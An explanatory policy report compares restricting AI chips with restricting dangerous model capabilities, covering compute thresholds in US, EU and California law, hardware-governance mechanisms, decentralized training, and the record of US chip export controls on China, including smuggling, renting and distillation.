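# Preventing AI catastrophe by restricting chips or by restricting dangerous capabilities

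## Chips, training compute and dangerous capabilities

Governments can try to prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting AI chips or by restricting dangerous capabilities. AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, on which developers train and run AI models. A chip restriction limits who may have these chips, how many they may have, or what they may run on them. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause mass harm or materially help a person cause it, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon. A capability restriction applies to any model with that capability, whatever chips its developer used. Governments already do some of both. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and California and the European Union require developers of the largest models to assess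 the dangers of those models.

The choice matters because a rule that restricts the wrong thing can leave the danger in place, burden people whose work is harmless, or both. For example, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with fewer than 10²³ arithmetic operations, two orders of magnitude below models like GPT-4. A dangerous model trained with as little compute as AlphaFold 2 would fall below any limit meant for models like GPT-4. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover every harmless model trained with a similar amount of compute.

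### How developers make and run a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data are the examples a model learns from. Algorithms determine the model's structure and how it learns. Chips supply the compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. People supply the expertise to combine the three. A better algorithm can reduce the need for more chips. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with about as much data and compute as their predecessors had, and it used both much more efficiently.

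The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a chip shortage would affect this stage most. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model with further examples or with rewards for good answers, which takes a moderate amount of compute and a lot of human labour. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful requests, release the finished system, and continue to monitor and update it.

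Inference means running a trained model. A single answer needs far less computation than a training run, but some systems serve millions of users, and by 2024 inference used most of the world's AI compute, according to Sastry and colleagues. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need even more computation per answer. The same chip can be used for training or inference, so a country that cannot buy chips loses capacity for both, whereas a limit on training compute does not stop people from running existing models.

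Developers can also pass abilities from one model to another through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The compute used to train the student can then be a poor guide to the total compute behind its abilities, which includes the compute used to train the teacher.

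### Three sources of catastrophe

California's 2025 law SB 53 regulates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, a model counts as frontier only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, including any later fine-tuning. The definition therefore excludes a small specialised model, even one that helped to kill thousands of people. Writers on AI policy usually use "catastrophe" more broadly, to mean mass harm from any AI system, up to the extinction of humanity. Such harm could result from deliberate misuse, loss of control over a system, or war between states.

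Deliberate misuse requires a person or group with harmful intentions and access to a capable model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The misuser can use a model that somebody else trained, which takes only a modest amount of inference.

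In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The concern is mainly about the most capable general-purpose models, which have so far required very large amounts of compute to develop.

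War between states is a different kind of problem, because governments acquire military AI on purpose and intend to keep control of it. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses, without a separate category for war. Sastry and colleagues include threats to international stability among the extreme risks of AI, but concede that specialised military AI may pose major risks while using little compute, and that governments will probably need other tools to address it. A law that applies to companies does little to reduce the risk of war unless it also applies to armies.

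### Four things a rule can act on

Restricting chips and restricting dangerous capabilities are two of several options. A government can regulate the possession of chips, the amount of compute used in a training run, the measured capabilities of the finished model, or the research and data behind a capability.

The American export controls restrict who can possess advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the list a year later. The controls exclude consumer products such as gaming chips. They apply before anyone trains a model and regardless of the buyer's purpose, so a Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory face the same prohibition. Supporters prefer to restrict chips because they are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, while anyone can copy data, algorithms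 and trained models.

Rules on training compute apply when training a model takes more than a set number of operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Sastry and colleagues reported in February 2024 that no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ and that one appeared to have reached the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

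A capability threshold is a level of ability at which further safety measures become necessary. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published such thresholds and that no regulator had yet adopted one. Many more companies had followed by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated a safety framework that year. A developer can apply a capability threshold only once it has at least a partly trained model to test, and the tests also have problems.

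Rules on research and data take effect earlier in a model's development. Sastry and colleagues mention requirements on the training data, technical methods and personnel involved in developing a model. A government might require developers to leave certain virology data out of pre-training, a rule that would apply to small models as much as to large ones. But data and methods spread easily, and officials cannot count them as they can count chips.

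Chips make large training runs possible, large runs tend to produce capable models, and capable models can contribute to harm, but each of these relationships is imperfect. Koessler and colleagues call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society has prepared. They call training compute a "very imperfect" proxy. The advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate and report it before the training run begins. How closely it tracks danger is a disputed empirical question.

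### Why a compute threshold is not a chip restriction

In most existing laws, a training-compute threshold determines who must provide information, and it does not restrict anyone's access to chips. People often confuse these thresholds with limits on chips because both concern computing power.

The EU's AI Act, for example, uses training compute as a shortcut for judging capabilities. According to *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* (Paul, Weiss), one ground for classing a model as a "systemic risk" is that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider can contest the presumption by showing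 from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. If the presumption stands, the provider may still train and sell the model, but must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

SB 53 follows a similar plan. Its main duties apply to developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, these developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Executive Order 14110 required developers above its thresholds to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. Its closest step to regulating hardware was a reporting rule for computing clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second,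 which is about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed given below. Owners only had to report each cluster's existence, location and size.

Most AI developers rent chips from cloud providers, so a company can cross a training compute threshold without owning any. A company that owns 100,000 chips but uses them all for inference will never cross it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that the decision on whether to proceed should be based on evidence about capabilities and risk.

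A legislature could use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to ban training runs, rather than only require developers to answer questions about them. Some proposals would require a licence for large runs. Sastry and colleagues also discuss "compute caps", which manufacturers would enforce by limiting how many chips can work together at high speed. Such a cap is both a hardware restriction and a compute threshold.

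### From chips to training compute

The link between a stock of chips and a training run is a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives it in this form (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models):

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%.

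NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips calculations involving zeros and is mainly useful in inference. Without sparsity, the peak speed is half that, about 989 trillion, according to the chip's datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024).

A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations in that time, or about 3.4 × 10²¹. Dividing a threshold by this number gives the number of H100s a developer needs to reach it in 100 days. The table also shows the electricity these chips would draw, estimated using Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling.

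| Training compute | H100s for a 100-day run | Power draw | Rules that use the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | about 29 | 40 kilowatts | Executive Order 14110 (biological models); EU guideline for "general-purpose" models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 290 | 400 kilowatts | None of those described here |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 2,900 | 4 megawatts | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Executive Order 14110; California's SB 53 |

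The results are approximate. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 39,000 chips, and at 50% it needs about 23,000. A developer who can train for 200 days needs half as many chips, and one with faster chips also needs fewer.

Officials can also check a developer's figure from the model's design. *Training compute thresholds*, a study on the EU's AI Act, describes both methods. For most language models, compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's answer. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours of H100 time yield 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That implies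 a utilisation of about 49%, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

Far more models exceed 10²³ FLOP of training compute than 10²⁶. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP that generate text, images or video, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The EU treats such models as general-purpose unless they do only a narrow task. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would pass that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed legal threshold will cover more developers each year.

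For a hardware restriction, the gap between the top and bottom rows matters more. A developer with 29,000 H100s can train one model using 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or a thousand models using 10²³ FLOP each. A government has to keep tens of thousands of chips from one developer to prevent the large run, but it would have to account for a few dozen to prevent a single small one. Even that may not be enough, because one server with eight H100s, a standard Nvidia product, can perform 10²³ FLOP in about a year.

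## The argument for restricting hardware

The best-known argument for restricting hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors who include researchers at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In outline:

1. The most capable general-purpose models, which are the likeliest to bring new dangers, need very large amounts of compute.
2. Rules on how people use finished models cannot prevent the worst harms, so governments must also oversee how developers make them.
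3. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a few firms control its supply chain.
4. Data, algorithms and trained models have these properties to a lesser degree.
5. Compute is therefore the most practical point at which to intervene in the development of the most capable models.

The authors do not recommend any one policy, and they disagree about which would be desirable. They use "compute governance" to cover counting chips and giving them to universities, as well as withholding them. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) makes the argument more briefly and adds that a government should not use compute as a tool merely because it can.

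The evidence that the most capable models need large amounts of compute is historical. The compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, growing by a factor of less than 100 over the same period. Most of the growth in compute came from developers who bought more chips and ran them together. They did so because performance on the training task, such as predicting the next word, improves predictably with compute, a pattern called a scaling law. However, scaling laws do not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill. The compute needed for any fixed level of ability also falls each year, so this premise supports control over the newest and most capable models but not over older abilities that now need little compute.

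Governments regulate how people use most products, but this approach would work less well for AI. A single copy of a model runs on little hardware, so officials cannot find every copy, and thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. Some harms also spread far beyond the computer that runs the model. For example, one user could design a pathogen and share the design widely. A model could also cause harm inside the company that made it, before its release. These points support oversight of AI development in general, but the case for using compute to do it depends on the properties of chips.

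### What makes compute easier to control

A large training cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s, announced by Amazon's cloud business, whose servers draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Sites have since grown. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 240-megawatt OpenAI site at Abilene that the company planned to expand to 1.2 gigawatts, as much as one of the world's largest aluminium smelters draws.

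Officials can find a large data center from satellite images, its heat or its electricity use. Learning what its chips are computing is harder, because climate models and molecular simulations also draw a lot of power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training. Small training runs are hard to detect because they use little power. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

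Access to compute can be restricted because a chip has limited capacity and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. A cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. The United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also easy to measure because each type of chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth, while no comparable measure exists for the skill of a research team. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill by the chip-hour. The largest customers can be identified by their spending alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations cost no less than $100 million in early 2024, and the hourly price and utilisation they assume imply about $520 million.

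The authors rate compute against the alternatives as follows:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements about a difference of degree. Trained models are rated the same as compute on concentration of supply, because few organisations develop the most capable ones. Rules could therefore apply to those organisations as well as to their chips.

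A government that wants to restrict chips can deal with a few firms instead of thousands of buyers, because a handful of firms lead each step of production. The designer is usually Nvidia, which by 2023 had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI models run. A factory then uses light to print the design on silicon. The most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which took decades to develop and which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. TSMC in Taiwan runs most of these factories. In 2020 it had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced classes of chip, and Samsung had the rest. The finished chips go to data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models.

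A 2023 essay in Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that American dominance of chip design would let the United States establish controls almost alone. These controls could leave most of the chip industry untouched. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

The chip supply chain may not stay concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and the assessments Ansari reviews differ on its progress. One describes China as generations behind in key equipment, while another describes Chinese chips as close to parity with recent Western designs. If China or anyone else builds a separate supply chain, the governments that now control the supply will lose much of their influence over who gets chips.

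### Ways to restrict hardware

The simplest restriction is to refuse to sell, as the United States does with its export controls on AI chips. It also restricts sales of the machines that make chips, so buyers cannot easily produce their own. These controls apply at the point of sale and do not let officials track chips afterwards. A barred customer may also buy through a third country or rent similar chips from a cloud company. Sastry and colleagues also discuss limiting supply for everyone, either through an annual production quota or through a reserve, in which governments would buy most new chips at market price and release them at a pace they choose.

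A chip registry would help regulators track resold chips. Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers. A regulator would store each number with the name of the chip's owner and update the entry whenever the chip changed owners, broke or went out of use. Fewer than two dozen factories can make such chips, so it would be difficult to produce many in secret.

Since many developers rent their chips, a registry would often show only the name of a cloud company. "Know your customer" rules, like those that banks follow, would require the cloud company to verify who is renting large amounts of compute, who ultimately owns that business, and what the compute is for. The company could count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could evade the check by splitting a run among several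 providers, who would notice only if they shared their records. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which BLOOM's training run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP is split into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

Compute caps would limit how fast chips can exchange data with chips outside their approved group, or pod. One proposal sets the limit at one gigabyte a second. Chips within a pod would still communicate at full speed, so the buyer could use them for research or to run existing models, but would struggle to combine thousands of chips for one large training run.

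Location checks would reveal whether someone had moved a chip to a forbidden country. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic question and times the answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

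The most ambitious proposals build the restriction into the chip itself. In one design, thousands of small security blocks each control part of the chip's essential circuitry. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and when it reaches zero, the block shuts down its part of the chip until a regulator issues a new cryptographic licence. Ten thousand blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. A second design puts a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world, in a sealed case that erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. Either design would give the licensing authority great power over other countries' computers, and hackers could try to seize that power. Some proposals therefore require several governments to jointly approve licences.

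### What governments can use now

Ansari reviewed the published proposals, grouped them into twenty mechanisms, and rated how close each was to use in April 2026. The main ratings are:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' usage records and power to refuse service | Usable now |
| Inspections of data centres | Usable now |
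| Customer identity checks | Near-term: needs engineering work |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal timing | Near-term |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term if outside the chip; speculative if built into it |
| On-chip metering and off-switches | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The ratings are based on published documents rather than new tests. A usable method can still be easy to evade. For example, software that classifies computing jobs by their power and network use recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

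Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. A programme that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Buyers could also try to alter the chips in their possession. Ansari thinks a government laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips but could not afford to do so on thousands of them. He thinks the protection would be good enough if tampering cost companies and criminals more than obeying the rule and left evidence when a state did it.

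In 2026, restricting hardware mostly means deciding who may buy or rent chips. Governments cannot yet reliably control what a rival computes on chips it has bought.

### Training spread over many sites

The claim that large training runs are detectable assumes that developers gather their chips at a few large sites. So far they have had good reason to. *Agora* (2026) explains that in ordinary training, every copy of the model must hold identical weights. After each step, the groups of chips exchange corrections and apply the same update before they continue. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Over a slow connection, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

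Newer methods need far less communication. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 72 billion weights in what they call the largest collaborative run over the internet yet. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 20 minutes, compressed the resulting changes more than 146-fold, and exchanged them over ordinary internet connections. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent roughly 94.5% of the time computing. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in conventional data centres and released in 2023, scored 65.6%.

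Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, assuming six operations per weight per token. The same formula gives about 2.9 × 10²³ for Psyche Consilience, a 2025 internet run, and 6 × 10²² for INTELLECT-1, a 2024 one. *DiLoCoX* (2025) trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, over a one-gigabit network, but its training compute can't be calculated from its size alone. Grok-3 had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, more than 200 times what Covenant-72B used a year later. The compute used in the largest internet runs grew about eightfold between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. If frontier runs kept doubling every six months, they grew five- or sixfold in that time and the gap closed only slightly, but two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

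On average, 17 participants contributed to training Covenant-72B at a time, with at least 135 chips between them. To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, they would have needed about 28,000 B200s. Lidin and colleagues think methods like theirs can scale to the largest runs, but their own run did not test this. Even if they are right, spreading the chips across many sites would make the sites harder to find, but the run would still need the chips. A reporting rule for large clusters would miss a participant with eight chips, but export controls or a registry could still apply to each participant's purchase.

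Volunteers could avoid those rules by using gaming hardware, but they would need an enormous amount of it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites Folding@home, a scientific project that pooled 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take more than three years, even with perfect efficiency.

These experiments make limits on the links between chips look much less effective. Participants in Covenant-72B needed download speeds of no more than 500 megabits a second, so a limit of one gigabyte a second, which is 16 times higher, would not have slowed them. A lower limit might have, but it would also interfere with more of the harmless work that the pods are supposed to allow.

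Large companies have a different reason to spread out their training. Transformer reports that it is difficult to supply five gigawatts of power in one place. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Microsoft and Google are building linked gigawatt-scale data centres and could divide one huge run among them. Each site would still be easy to find.

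Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require control of all computing infrastructure. Ansari thinks frontier training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. The evidence up to 2026 does not yet support Mueller's claim for frontier models, but it largely does for models the size of Covenant-72B, because a group can train one on fewer than 20 servers in different cities. Covenant-72B was easy to notice because its developers used a public blockchain and exchanged updates through one company's storage service, but a group that wanted to hide its training could use other channels.

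### The authors' guardrails

Sastry and colleagues warn that their own proposals could do harm. Monitoring could expose private information and trade secrets, officials could abuse their power over chips, and large companies could bend the rules in their own favour. The authors propose five guardrails:

- Exclude small-scale AI computing and chips that are not for AI.
- Use methods that protect privacy, such as a check that tells the regulator only whether a developer complied.
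- Use compute controls only for risks that justify prevention in advance. Heim and colleagues give the example of a harm so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards.
- Review the thresholds and the lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Limit by law what regulators may demand, and provide safeguards such as judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

The exemption for small-scale computing protects students, hobbyists and start-ups, but it also exempts any dangerous model small enough to train or run on such hardware. The authors accept this, noting that researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, and that a protein-folding model can give useful results in only a few runs. They write that compute rules could not reliably reach hardware on this scale.

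They mention measuring a system's capabilities directly as one alternative for such uses and for specialised military AI. They also suggest giving large computing resources to people working on defences against biological and cyber attacks, so that those defences exist before cheap hardware can produce the same dangers.

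## What chip export controls have achieved

American export controls on AI chips for China are the main real-world test of hardware restriction. They began in October 2022, and no other government has tried for so long to keep AI chips from a large country that wants them and can pay for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. There is good evidence that China is short of chips, but it is much less certain how far the controls have delayed Chinese AI.

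### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules defined the forbidden chips partly by how quickly they exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China until the bureau tightened the rules in October 2023.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the controls beyond China. It required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips, sorted countries into tiers, and covered the weights of some closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the bureau then announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. The older controls on China stayed in force.

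President Trump loosened those controls in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20, which the United States had let Nvidia sell there in limited quantities. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales and introduced case-by-case review. The Chinese government then told its AI companies to hold off buying, in order to protect its own chip industry, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that treats AI as a leading global risk.

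In November 2026 the United States restricted the renting of chips as well as their sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts to supply such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already supplies them has 90 days to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. It repeals the diffusion framework, which the bureau acknowledges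 it never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. WilmerHale calls this low because the diffusion framework would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

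Renting chips had looked legal before November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rules barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China but did not specify whether this included chips that a Chinese company used remotely. The bureau had once advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, but it now maintains that the 2023 rules covered renting all along. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, because Congress has not passed a bill that would have granted it. The new rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect, so the evidence on the controls comes from years when Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy.

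### Signs of a shortage

Chinese developers complain that they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, but the embargo on advanced chips. In April 2026, Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of chips because of both export controls and limited capital. Lifting the controls would not give a start-up the money to buy more chips.

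80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China and makes about 50 times as much each year. It attributes the difference in production largely to export controls. Some of that difference predates the controls, since TSMC already made most of the world's advanced chips in 2020, but the controls have made it harder for China to catch up. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could obtain Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of the AI chips it made in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

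In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The same study examined 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

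Nobody knows exactly how much compute China has. These are the main estimates, in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100):

| Source | Quantity estimated | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | China's total, from a count of chips | about 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, second article | China's total, from the work its chips do | about 2.8 million |
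| Institute for Progress, reported by ServerNews | China's total in 2026 | 4.6 million, of which about 1 million rented abroad |
| Institute for Progress, reported by ServerNews | Forecast for 2027 | 8.8 million, of which 2.8 million rented abroad |

Two writers for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, separately estimated China's total stock of AI chips and were surprised to reach almost the same number. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate depends on an uncertain assumption. The second writer calculated that China's AI services and training need about 558,000 installed H100-equivalents, then divided by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's AI chips in operation at any moment. He considers 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

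Even the higher estimates are small compared with American purchases. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it helps Google make, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is between two-fifths and three-quarters of the total compute these studies attribute to China.

### Chips and computing power that get through

Smugglers have supplied a substantial part of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that smugglers had diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, it puts the likely total at 660,000, or about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000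 to several hundred thousand. It estimated that these chips provided 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year.

Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China through Malaysia. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Enforcement seems to have had some effect on this route. 80,000 Hours reports that after the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require permits for AI chip exports, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The fall does not show how much of the trade moved to other countries.

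Chinese companies get more computing power by renting chips than by smuggling them, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese companies also buy chips that the rules allow. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the limits. The cards are meant for gaming and design, but the companies used them for AI.

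The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, counting legal imports, smuggling and renting. The controls have made American chips scarce in China, but China still depends on them. It might become less dependent in time. Huawei has announced that a new chip for training models will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, though a shortage of memory limits how many Huawei can make.

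### Copying from American models

Export controls on chips do not cover the answers that American models give to users. Chinese developers can train their own models on these answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, and the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" in April, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Anthropic claims that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. China rejects the accusations.

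Distillation weakens a chip restriction in two ways (CNAS 2026). First, an American company's chips produce the training data, so the Chinese developer can use its own scarce chips for something else. Second, once one Chinese developer has gained an ability this way, others can distil from its model instead of an American one.

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as quadrupling China's chips would. Researchers expect a country with a sixteenth of America's compute to be about 13 months behind. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute shortens the lag by 3.25 months. Quadrupling the chips is two doublings, which would reduce the lag to 6.5 months, the same lag that researchers observe.

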